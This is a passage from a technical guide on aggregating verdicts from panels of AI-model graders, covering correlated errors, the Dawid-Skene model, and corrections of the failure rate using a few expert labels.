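The majority vote fell 8 to 22 points short of the prediction on the three inference datasets. It barely beat the best single grader on MNLI and lost to it on the other three datasets. Removing any one of six graders from the MNLI panel would have raised its accuracy.

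Shared mistakes also made unanimous votes less reliable. All nine graders agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Independent graders would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature left the effective number of votes on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Choosing models from different companies also made little difference. Pairs from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

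Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. The rate was higher for models from the same developer, and also for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A panel of the best available models may therefore make especially similar errors.

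### Can better weights recover the loss?

Kohli concludes that accuracy weighting and the Dawid-Skene model, which estimates error rates from the verdicts alone, can't correct for shared mistakes. The best result from either method was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid-Skene closed 11% of the shortfall. Accuracy weighting closed less than 1% on MNLI and none elsewhere, even though its weights came from the correct answers to other items in the same dataset, which few teams would have.

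But this was a weak test of weighting, because the graders' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%. With weights that similar, any five graders outweigh the other four, so the weights could do little except break ties. Log-odds weights from the same accuracies would also have changed almost nothing.

Giving all the weight to the best grader would have closed 46% of the shortfall on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Kohli used the same labels to pick the best grader and to score it, but with 1,000 items, luck could account for less than two points of that grader's 6.5-point lead on SNLI. With 60 labels, a team would often pick the wrong grader.

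Weights help more when graders differ widely in quality. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, combined GPT-5 with two weaker models and used 500 questions to set the weights. Accuracy weighting raised the panel's accuracy from 84.7% to 88.1%, and adding a penalty for shared errors raised it only to 88.2%. Most of the benefit probably came from letting GPT-5 outvote the other two.

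Other methods try to model what causes the shared errors. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of quality on graders' scores from the effects of shared biases, such as a bias toward long answers. Across 12 benchmarks, this cut error by up to 26.8% without expert labels. Kohli argues that such methods face the same limit but did not test them. By default, CARE's version for numerical scores assumes that quality is the strongest influence the graders share. If length affects all their scores more strongly, the method could measure length instead of quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items in such cases.

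### Ambiguous items

Some of the shared "errors" in Kohli's study may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. The items come from a dataset that Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built to study human disagreement. For its MNLI and SNLI parts, they chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine graders got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most.

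Even a modest rate of label errors can make independent graders look correlated. Suppose nine graders are each 90% accurate and independent, but the expert's pass-or-fail label is wrong on 10% of answers. When the label is wrong, most of the graders are right, so they appear to be wrong together. Each grader appears to be wrong on 18% of answers, and any two appear to be wrong together on 9%, instead of the 3.2% expected by chance. The measured correlation is 0.39, so the formula gives 2.18 votes instead of nine. The match with Kohli's MNLI result is a coincidence.

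Ambiguity doesn't explain most of Kohli's result, though. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. The panel for AlphaNLI, whose items were not chosen for disagreement, had 2.48. RewardBench, where the preferred answers are fixed in advance, had the lowest figure.

### A panel that beat its best grader

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, July 2026), a paper from Amazon, reported a panel that had about as many effective votes but did much better. The graders checked whether product descriptions supported a stated detail, such as a colour or material. The panel combined seven models with three prompts each, and the resulting 21 configurations judged 12,726 products in four languages. Their mean error correlation was 0.36, so they provided about 2.6 effective votes. Their majority vote was about 95% accurate, compared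 with 92.1% for the best single configuration.

A panel beats its best member when the accuracy gained by voting, measured from the graders' average, is larger than the best member's lead over that average. On MNLI, Kohli's graders averaged 67.5%. Voting added 4.5 points and the best grader was 4.3 points above average, so the panel beat its best grader by only about 0.2 points. Amazon's configurations averaged 88.0%. Voting added about 7 points, and the best configuration was only 4 points above average. The effective number of votes can't show this difference because it doesn't account for how accurate the graders are.

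The tasks also differ in that people often disagree about what a sentence implies, whereas a description usually either gives a product's colour or doesn't. An expert checked 100 of Amazon's unanimous verdicts that matched the original labels and found no errors.

But the way Amazon obtained its reference labels favoured the panel. Each product came with a label from the process that generated its description. If the panel's majority matched that label, Scarinci and colleagues accepted it without human review, which happened for 88.9% of products. On those products, the panel was automatically counted as right and any configuration that disagreed with it was counted as wrong. After checking 400 of these labels, they estimated that 2.4% of the accepted labels were wrong. Correcting for this would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%. If the best configuration usually shared the panel's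 mistakes on those products, the panel's lead would shrink from three percentage points to one or two.

The correlation between graders was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Each "family" was a single model with three prompts, so the comparison is between changing the prompt and changing the model. Three graders with a correlation of 0.53 provide 1.46 effective votes, and three with 0.34 provide 1.79. Three models with one prompt each also had a higher average accuracy (91.8%) than one model with three prompts (89.9%).

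Running the same prompt again usually adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled several verdicts from the same model on LLMBar and found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model were only two points more accurate than one.

### How many labels it takes to measure shared errors

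The team with 60 labels might want to measure which of its five graders make the same mistakes. The evidence comes only from items that a grader got wrong, and a grader that is 80% accurate gets about 12 of the 60 wrong. If two such graders share five of their 12 errors, the correlation between their errors is 0.27. It is 0.38 if they share six and 0.48 if they share seven.

With a true correlation of 0.39, the standard error is about 0.15, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. Five graders form ten pairs, and even if all ten had the same true correlation, the estimates would typically range from about 0.2 to 0.6. Some pairs would therefore look much more correlated than others purely by chance.

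The average over all pairs is more stable. Kohli found that the effective number of votes stabilized at around 200 to 300 items. His MNLI graders were wrong on about a third of items, so each made 65 to 100 errors. Graders that are 80% accurate would need about 325 to 500 labels to make that many errors. With 60 labels, the team may be able to tell that its five graders are worth far fewer than five votes, but not which ones duplicate each other.

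Weights that depend on the correlation between every pair of graders are therefore risky. Kohli tried weights that minimise the panel's correlated error, estimating them from about 800 items at a time. These weights raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

The 4,940 unlabelled answers can help here. When verdicts are pass or fail, two graders disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so

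share both get wrong = (error rate 1 + error rate 2 − disagreement rate) / 2.

Two graders that are each 80% accurate would disagree on 32% of answers if their errors were independent, on about 19% if their errors had a correlation of 0.39, and on none if the graders were copies. The team can measure disagreement on all 5,000 answers to within about one percentage point. Estimates of the graders' error rates depend on the 60 expert labels, so it remains uncertain how many errors the graders share. But among graders with similar accuracy, the pairs that disagree least share the most errors.

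### Grouping graders and adding a different kind

The simplest precaution is to group graders by underlying model, or by model family, and cap each group's total weight. Suppose three of the team's five graders are the same model with different prompts, and the other two each use a different model. With equal weights, those three graders decide the result whenever they agree. With a cap of one vote per model, they get a third of a vote each.

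The cap is mainly useful as protection against high correlation among the three prompts. With Amazon's correlations of 0.53 and 0.34, it slightly lowers the five graders' effective votes, from 1.93 with equal weights to 1.90. If the three prompts have a correlation of 0.9, it raises the figure from 1.65 to 1.81. It also uses no expert labels.

The team should also avoid graders closely related to the assistant under test. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that all nine graders they tested gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. If every grader is related to the assistant, they may all miss the same failures.

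A different kind of grader can be more useful than another prompt. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge 3,241 computer programs, then replaced one randomly chosen model's vote with the result of running about a fifth of each program's tests. The effective number of votes hardly changed, from 2.61 to 2.57, but accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%. All of the gain came from the 16% of programs on which the models had split 4 to 3, because changing one vote can't reverse any other result. A team with an expensive check could therefore run it only on these close votes and get the same verdicts.

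Shu's tests were an unusually favourable addition because they were a subset of the tests that defined the right answer, so they never rejected a correct program. The tests alone were 87.6% accurate and the best single model was 87.2% accurate, so each beat the panel even after the replacement. For the medicine assistant, a comparable check might be a program that compares stated doses with an official drug reference. It would miss many kinds of bad advice, but it would not share the models' errors about doses. The team should compare it with the pharmacist's labels on dosing answers before giving it one vote among six, because on those answers it may be accurate enough to override the models.

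## Estimating grader accuracy from verdicts without expert labels

The pharmacist has labelled only 60 answers, but the five graders have marked all 5,000. Their verdicts on the other 4,940 are also evidence of their accuracy, because graders that are usually right will usually agree with one another. The Dawid-Skene model uses this agreement to estimate each grader's accuracy without any expert labels. It can work well when the graders make their errors independently. If their errors are correlated, it can rank the graders in the wrong order, and marking more answers doesn't correct the ranking.

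### The model and its algorithm

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate error rates in patient records when nobody knows the true answer. A review by Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, describes their example, in which five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery. The model makes four assumptions:

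- Every item has a true class that nobody observes, such as "fail" or "pass".
- Each class has a fixed frequency. With two classes, this is just the prevalence of failure, π.
- Each grader has a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each verdict for each true class. With two classes, it contains only the grader's sensitivity *s* and specificity *t*.
- The graders' errors are conditionally independent, as log-odds weights also assume.

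These assumptions give a probability for every pattern of verdicts. The probability that graders 1 and 2 fail an answer and grader 3 passes it is

π *s*₁*s*₂(1 − *s*₃) + (1 − π)(1 − *t*₁)(1 − *t*₂)*t*₃.

The first term covers answers that truly fail, and the second covers those that truly pass. Fitting the model means finding the values of π, *s* and *t* that make the observed verdicts most probable.

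If the team knew the true classes, it could count each grader's errors. If it knew the error rates, it could work out the probable classes with Bayes' rule. It knows neither, so the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Guess each answer's probability of failing, for example from the share of graders that failed it.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional labels, and calculate the prevalence and each grader's sensitivity and specificity from them.
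3. Use those figures to recalculate each answer's probability of failing.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Here is one cycle for six answers and three graders, X, Y and Z:

| Answer | X | Y | Z | Starting probability of failing | After one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fail | fail | fail | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 2 | fail | fail | pass | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 3 | fail | pass | pass | 0.33 | 0.25 |
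| 4 | pass | pass | fail | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 5 | pass | pass | pass | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 6 | pass | pass | pass | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The starting probabilities add up to 2.33 failures, so the prevalence is 2.33 / 6 = 39%. X failed answers 1, 2 and 3, which contain 1 + 0.67 + 0.33 = 2 of the 2.33 failures, so its sensitivity is 86%. It passed answers 4, 5 and 6, which contain 2.67 of the 3.67 passes, so its specificity is 73%. The same calculations give Y a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 91%, and Z a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 82%.

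Step 3 applies these figures to each answer. For answer 2, the "fail" term is 0.39 × 0.86 × 0.71 × 0.43 = 0.102, and the "pass" term is 0.61 × 0.27 × 0.09 × 0.82 = 0.012. The probability that answer 2 fails is therefore 0.102 / (0.102 + 0.012) = 0.89. Answers 3 and 4 each got one "fail", but answer 3 now has the higher probability of failing because its "fail" came from X, which agrees with the other graders more often than Z does. In the next cycle, X's sensitivity rises to 93% and Z's falls to 48%.

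Six answers are far too few to give meaningful estimates, but the example shows that the algorithm's only evidence about a grader is its agreement with the other graders. Step 3 is the same weighted vote as before, with one log-odds weight for a grader's "fail" and another for its "pass", but the weights now come from unlabelled answers.

No cycle makes the observed verdicts less probable under the model, and Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". It can still stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so running it from several starting points is sensible.

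Walter and Irwig fitted the model to the verdicts of three radiologists who checked X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickened lung linings. The estimated prevalence was 5.4%, and the estimated sensitivities were 76%, 64% and 75%, with standard errors of 11, 17 and 12 points. The 60 expert labels, which included a dozen true failures, gave a standard error of 12.5 points for Grader A's sensitivity, so in this case three readings of 1,692 X-rays gave estimates of sensitivity about as precise as the one from those labels. The second radiologist seems the weakest, but Walter and Irwig note that the verdicts are also consistent with the other two making the same errors.

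### Why two graders are too few

Walter and Irwig use a counting argument to show how many graders the model needs. *J* graders giving pass-or-fail verdicts can produce 2^*J* patterns of verdicts. The pattern frequencies add up to 100%, so 2^*J* − 1 of them are free to vary. The model has 2*J* + 1 unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each grader, plus the prevalence.

| Graders | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
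|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |

With two graders, very different explanations can fit the same verdicts exactly. Suppose both graders fail 16% of answers, both pass 52%, and each fails another 16% that the other passes. These frequencies fit a case where 20% of answers truly fail and both graders have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. They fit equally well if 50% of answers truly fail and both graders have a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 92%. Collecting the two graders' verdicts on more answers wouldn't show which explanation is right.

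Three graders are just enough if all three verdicts carry some information about the true class. With any number of graders, the predicted frequencies stay the same if the true classes "fail" and "pass" are swapped, each sensitivity *s* becomes 1 − *t*, and each specificity *t* becomes 1 − *s*. To resolve this ambiguity, teams normally assume that most graders are better than chance.

With more than two classes, at least three graders are still needed, but the number of unknowns grows quickly. In the anaesthetists' data, each confusion matrix had 12 unknown error rates. Walter and Irwig warn that such estimates are likely to be very unstable unless the sample is very large.

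### Two graders and 400 labels

In *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) used the model with only two graders. They collected about 35,000 code comments that mention AI tools. The graders, both AI models, sorted the comments into six types of task, such as writing new code or fixing a bug, plus a "false positive" class for comments that didn't describe AI use, such as one written by a programmer called Claude. Two graders and seven classes give 48 free frequencies, fewer than the model's 90 unknowns.

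Al Mujahid and colleagues made up for the missing information with 400 human labels, which they used to set the starting values for the class frequencies and confusion matrices. They also added a mild prior that favoured correct verdicts. When many solutions fit the verdicts equally well, the starting point and the prior determine which one the algorithm finds. Both matter most for the 11,781 comments, a third of the total, on which the two models disagreed. Each disagreement is one vote against one, so the final label depends on the confusion matrices and class frequencies.

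Four hundred labels is a lot for most teams, but the rarer classes had few, with only about 13 for documentation. The "false positive" class seems to have had none, because the annotators removed 173 false positives before settling on the 500 comments that supplied the labels. The model still put 7,697 comments (22%) in that class, and the study excluded them. That total is plausible, since the annotators had rejected about 26% of the comments they examined. But the 100 labels held back for checking came from the same 500 comments, so they couldn't show how many of the comments in that class were real false positives.

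The results also differ from the human labels. Bug fixing made up about 6% of the comments that people had assigned to a specific task, but only 1.5% of the full set. Improving existing code rose from about 5% to 16%. The people labelled a random sample, and the fall in bug fixing is too large to be sampling error, so it more likely comes from the two models' errors. Al Mujahid and colleagues instead attribute the low figure to how developers use AI.

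The combined verdicts had an AC1 (the alternative to kappa that rises when one class is common) of 0.70 for task type on the held-out labels. The study doesn't report AC1 for either model alone, so it is unclear whether combining them helped.

### When the consensus is wrong

The model's most serious weakness appears when some graders share errors. Suppose half of all answers fail, and each grader is as accurate on passing answers as on failing ones. Grader X is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of those of graders Y and Z. Y and Z are each right 80% of the time but share many mistakes, so they are both wrong on 11% of answers, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

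Now imagine a different panel in which all three graders are independent, with X right 80% of the time and Y and Z right 90% of the time. The two panels would produce every pattern of verdicts equally often:

| Who disagrees with the other two | Answers per 1,000 | X is right, real panel | X is right, imagined panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 650 | 639 | 648 |
| X | 170 | 99 | 8 |
| Y | 90 | 81 | 72 |
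| Z | 90 | 81 | 72 |

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that graders err independently, so it can only describe the imagined panel. It therefore estimates accuracies of 80% for X and 90% each for Y and Z, although X is actually more accurate than the other two. When X disagrees with both Y and Z, X is right 58% of the time, but the model's estimate is 5%. Weighting the graders by the model's estimates makes the panel 87% accurate, which is worse than X alone and below the 95% that the model predicts.

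A short formula shows why this happens. Write cov(X, Y) for the covariance of two graders' verdicts, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Under the model's assumptions,

π(1 − π)(*s* + *t* − 1)² for X = cov(X, Y) × cov(X, Z) / cov(Y, Z).

The left side grows with X's skill. Mistakes shared by Y and Z increase the covariance between them. That covariance is the denominator in the formula for X, so X's estimated skill falls. It is in the numerator of the matching formulas for Y and Z, so their estimated skill rises.

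Even when every grader's true error rates are known, assuming that graders err independently can give a very inaccurate probability for the true label. Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three graders, two of which usually agree with each other while the third usually differs. For one pattern of verdicts, a calculation that uses the correct error rates but assumes independence gives a 97% probability that the true label is 1, when the correct probability is 4%.

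Ba and colleagues call this false confidence "correlation collapse". In one experiment, they used the Dawid-Skene model's uncertainty to flag doubtful majority verdicts. The majority was still wrong on 22% of the Chatbot Arena items in the half that this method ranked safest. The model also did little to improve Kohli's panels.

### Adding a few expert labels

The easiest way to include the pharmacist's labels is to fix the classes of those 60 answers. The algorithm holds their probabilities of failing at 0 or 1 and updates the probabilities only for the other 4,940. Another option is to turn the labels into priors. Grader A's sensitivity, for example, gets a prior worth 9 successes and 3 errors, and its specificity gets one worth 39 successes and 9 errors. If the prevalence gets a matching prior of 12 failures and 48 passes, this is the same calculation as fixing the classes.

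More unlabelled data can help when the model fits the data. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025), which combines the scores of several classifiers, found that its estimates improved with more unlabelled data. The labels can also show which class is which, though not always.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applied a related model to repeated verdicts from AI models in 42 settings. One version was given the true class of 10% of the items. It did not require the verdicts to be better than chance, but it sometimes got the direction wrong when there were few labels and the verdicts barely separated the classes. According to the paper, labels on other items can't add information about an item beyond what its own ratings contain.

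A more common problem is that the unlabelled answers outweigh the labels. The fitting procedure adds up the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data) over all the answers. For the panel in which X is the best grader but Y and Z share mistakes, we can compare the model's log-likelihood under the true accuracies of X, Y and Z (90%, 80%, 80%) with its log-likelihood under the reversed ones (80%, 90%, 90%).

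- Each labelled answer favours the true accuracies by 0.125 on average, so 60 of them favour the truth by about 7.5.
- Each unlabelled answer favours the reversed accuracies by 0.061 on average, so 4,940 of them favour the reversal by about 300.

The unlabelled answers favour the reversed accuracies because the true ones, combined with the assumption of independence, imply that Y and Z will disagree on 32% of answers, but they disagree on only 18%. The 60 labels alone would make the true accuracies nearly 2,000 times as likely as the reversed ones. But a labelled answer counts only about twice as much as an unlabelled one, and there are 82 times as many unlabelled answers. With more than about 125 unlabelled answers, the reversed accuracies become more likely.

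One remedy is to give each unlabelled answer less weight. If all 4,940 together counted as much as 60 answers, they would favour the reversal by only 3.6, and the labels would outweigh them. *Towards well-specified semi-supervised model-based classifiers via structural adaptation* (2017) credits Fox-Roberts and Rosten with a weighting strategy for the same problem. But the right weight depends on how wrong the model is, and a team that has to reduce it this much would gain little from the unlabelled answers.

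### Testing the model with labels

A few dozen labels are often more useful for testing the model than for fitting it. The team can fit the model without the labels and then check the labelled answers where the model gives the highest probability that a particular grader is wrong. In the example, X would disagree with both other graders on about 10 of the 60 labelled answers. The chance that X is right on at least three of those 10 would be only about 1% if the model were correct, but it is 98% with the real panel. Checking the 60 labels would therefore almost always show that the model is wrong, even though adding them to the data wouldn't correct it.

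The team can also check whether the estimates drift as unlabelled data are added. It fits the accuracies to the 60 labels alone, then adds 100 unlabelled answers, then 1,000, then all 4,940. The estimates should settle near the label-only values if the model is right, but the 2017 paper argues that the gap should widen as more data are added if the model is wrong. In the example, X's estimated accuracy would fall from about 90% to about 80%. The label-only estimate has a standard error of 3.9 points, so a drop of two or three points could easily be sampling error, but a drop of 10 points is a warning that the model may be wrong.

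A team with at least four graders can test the model's fit without labels by comparing the observed frequency of each verdict pattern with the model's prediction. Five graders give 31 free frequencies and 11 unknowns, which leaves 20 degrees of freedom for the test. Three graders leave none, so the model can fit the example perfectly even though it ranks the graders in the wrong order. Walter and Irwig warn that this test may miss real dependence between graders, and that a poor fit can have other causes, such as a grader that changes over time. Balasubramanian and colleagues also suggest looking for correlations between graders that remain after the model has accounted for the true class, and checking whether different starting points give the same answer.

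### Relaxing the assumptions

Some answers are harder to grade than others, which makes graders err on the same items, but the original model assumes that a grader is equally likely to err on every item of the same class. GLAD, a 2009 model by Whitehill and colleagues, therefore gives each item a difficulty and each grader a skill. On the hardest items, every grader's accuracy falls to 50%, so agreement on those items is little evidence that the verdict is correct. But the accuracy of a grader with any skill never falls below 50%, so GLAD can't describe items on which most of the graders are confidently wrong. It also assumes that graders' errors are independent once skill and difficulty are known.

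Other models represent dependence between graders directly. Balasubramanian and colleagues add a term for each pair of graders that makes them more or less likely to give the same verdict. They used six graders and no expert labels in the fitting. Compared with a weighted vote that assumes independence, this raised accuracy from 82% to 90% on relevance (fitted to 2,500 items), from 72% to 79% on toxicity (3,000 items) and from 61% to 68% on summaries (1,000 items). The gains come from the version in which the pair terms can differ between the two classes. With five graders, that version has 31 unknowns and 31 free frequencies, so the team in the running example would have no spare frequencies to test it with.

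Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) had the same problem with medical tests in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, where adding dependence terms left more unknowns than the data could determine. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends choosing the dependent tests in advance, based on how they work. For AI graders, the obvious choice is those that share an underlying model. If three of the team's five graders are one model with different prompts, the team could merge them into one. That would leave three graders, just enough to fit the original latent class model but not to test it.

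CARE, the method from Zhao and colleagues that separates quality from shared biases, has two versions. Both attribute the correlations between graders' scores to a few direct links between particular graders and a few hidden influences on many graders. CARE-SVD treats the strongest hidden influence as quality. CARE-Tensor uses the direct links to sort the graders into three groups whose scores should be independent once quality and the shared bias are known. It then treats the groups much as the original model treats three graders.

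Zhao and colleagues compared these methods on six sets of classification or preference questions, using 11 to 20 models as graders. MACE, an older method, allows for graders that sometimes answer without regard to the item. These are the accuracies in percent:

| | Chatbot Arena | CivilComments | PKU-BETTER | PKU-SAFER | SHP | Summarize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 51.7 | 69.1 | 70.1 | 69.8 | 62.6 | 60.0 |
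| Average score | 55.1 | 69.0 | 72.6 | 71.7 | 63.4 | 68.3 |
| Dawid-Skene | 54.6 | 73.5 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| GLAD | 51.0 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 67.1 | 64.4 | 71.8 |
| MACE | 55.0 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 73.5 | 58.0 | 70.6 |
| CARE-SVD | 58.0 | 77.8 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| CARE-Tensor | 56.4 | 74.9 | 77.9 | 73.1 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

Dawid-Skene beat the majority vote on three datasets and did worse on the other three, twice by about 15 points. A team without labels wouldn't know which kind of dataset it had. CARE-Tensor is the only method in the table that beat both the majority vote and the average score on all six. CARE-SVD was best on two datasets and worst on SHP, so choosing the wrong version can give worse results than using neither. On six further datasets with numerical scores, CARE-SVD always had the lowest error. The largest reported gain was 26.8% over a majority vote, and on the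 same dataset the gain over a plain average was 9%.

CARE-Tensor still assumes that the graders form three independent groups and that the strongest shared influence identifies which hidden states are the good ones. With five graders, at least one group would contain a single grader. The team could use some of its expert labels to check which hidden states are the good ones.

A grader may also be better on some topics than on others. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2024) trains a small language model to read each item and predict the graders' verdicts. The prediction has to pass through a pair of numbers that estimate the true class. In one version, each grader's estimated skill also depends on the text, so its vote can count for more on some questions than on others. With graders of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this version beat a majority vote by 4.9 points on HaluEval (spotting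 made-up statements in dialogue), 1.3 on TruthfulQA (judging whether answers are true) and 0.5 on Chatbot Arena. Plain Dawid-Skene beat the majority vote by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 points.

Much of the gain on HaluEval came from the small language model itself, since training it only to imitate the majority vote added 2.6 points. On Chatbot Arena, showing each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the verdicts raised the majority vote's score by 2.4 points, far more than any of the weighting methods did.

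SkillAggregation still assumes that graders' errors are independent once the true class and the text are known, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their graders sometimes made correlated errors. They also used 250 labelled items per task to tune the method, so it isn't label-free in practice. With only 1,000 unlabelled items, its results were noisy and did not always beat a majority vote.

Bayesian versions of these models put a prior on every unknown, which helps when data are scarce. But the range of accuracies they produce is only as reliable as the model's assumptions. With thousands of answers and graders that share errors, the range can be narrow and centred on the wrong value.

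*Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) tests a more flexible Bayesian approach in simulations of medical tests. Its models include dependence terms with shrinkage priors, which pull each term towards zero unless the data support it. This can stabilise a model with many terms, but it favours independence whenever the verdicts don't show whether graders' errors are related. With X, Y and Z, independence fits the verdicts perfectly, so such a prior would favour the reversed ranking. To avoid this, the team would need expert labels or a separate reason to think that Y and Z make the same mistakes.

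## Correcting an average score with a few expert labels

Expert labels can correct a grader's estimate of the failure rate, but the correction has its own sampling error. With 60 expert labels, one common correction gives a less precise failure rate than using those labels alone.

### Using sensitivity and specificity

A grader's "fail" verdicts include failures that it caught and good answers that it wrongly failed. If the true failure rate is θ, the grader reports a rate of

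*p* = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to allocate the calibration labels that shortens the interval.

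Grader A failed 30% of the 60 labelled answers, with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 81.25%. If it fails 32% of the other 4,940, the corrected failure rate is (0.32 + 0.8125 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.8125 − 1) = 0.1325 / 0.5625 = 23.6%.

The smaller the divisor, the more the correction magnifies errors in the reported rate. Dividing by 0.5625 turns an error of one point into 1.8 points. If sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.1, the same error would become 10 points. If they added up to exactly 1, the grader would fail good and bad answers equally often, and the formula would divide by zero. The formula can also give a negative failure rate. Grader A wrongly fails 18.75% of good answers, so this happens whenever its reported rate is below 18.75%.

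Graders with a small divisor are common. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

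Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a grader can have high overall accuracy while missing most of the invalid items. A grader that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback is 91% accurate, slightly worse than accepting everything. The correction for this grader divides by 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21. Sixty random labels would include only four or five invalid items. Suppose there are four and the grader accepts 94.4% of all feedback. The corrected share of valid feedback is about 92% if the grader rejected one of the four and 97% if it rejected two. If it rejected none, the divisor is negative and the corrected share is 140%.

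*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions in conversation, describes a grader with a sensitivity of about 20% that reported no failures in one batch. Dividing zero by 0.2 still gives zero, so the formula could not correct the estimate. The study concludes that nobody can bound the true failure rate in such a batch without separate human labels. It also warns that the 20% is the share of kinds of failure that the grader catches, whereas the correction needs the share of failing turns.

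The correction works better with an accurate grader. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. Its sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity was 91/94, which gives a divisor of 0.84. The study computed an interval by resampling the 82 papers 10,000 times and drawing a new sensitivity and specificity each time, so the interval included uncertainty about the grader. The calibration set contained no pairs comparing two human reviewers, so the study had to assume that the same error rates applied to those pairs.

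Reusing error rates is the main attraction of the method. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a team could in principle measure a grader's sensitivity and specificity once and apply them to several assistants. This is safe only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on each assistant's answers. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) describes a case where the rates differ. Suppose a grader marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every assistant under test is right whenever the grader is. The assistants then differ only on questions that the grader gets wrong, and on those it marks correct answers as wrong, so better assistants get lower scores.

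Jain and colleagues relied on stable error rates and got good results. They fitted the equation for *p* to all 196 combinations of 14 graders and 14 writers, using expert labels for five of the writers. The largest error in a writer's estimated share of valid feedback was 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 points for the best voting rule, which rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 graders did. But labelling five writers' feedback takes about 5,000 labels, so the method doesn't suit a team with only 60 labels. The voting rule also used labels to set its threshold of four. It caught only 31% of the invalid feedback, and its averages were close mainly because it rejected nearly as many valid items as it accepted invalid ones.

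### Prediction-powered inference

PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the error rates. It starts from an identity:

true average = grader's average + average of (expert − grader).

The team estimates the first term from the many answers without expert labels and the second from the few that have them. With *N* unlabelled answers, *n* labelled ones, grader scores *f* and expert labels *y*, the estimate is

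(1/*N*) Σ *f* + (1/*n*) Σ (*y* − *f*).

If the labelled answers are a random sample, this is right on average, however biased the grader is.

Suppose the team tests a second assistant on 5,000 new answers, and the pharmacist labels a new random 60. Here is how a lenient grader, Grader H, does on them:

| | Expert: fail | Expert: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader H: fail** | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| **Grader H: pass** | 10 | 42 | 52 |
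| **Total** | 18 | 42 | 60 |

The pharmacist passed 70% of these answers and Grader H passed 86.7%, so the correction is −16.7 percentage points. If Grader H passes 85% of the other 4,940, the PPI estimate of the pass rate is 85 − 16.7 = 68.3%.

The variance of the estimate is

Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *f*)/*n*.

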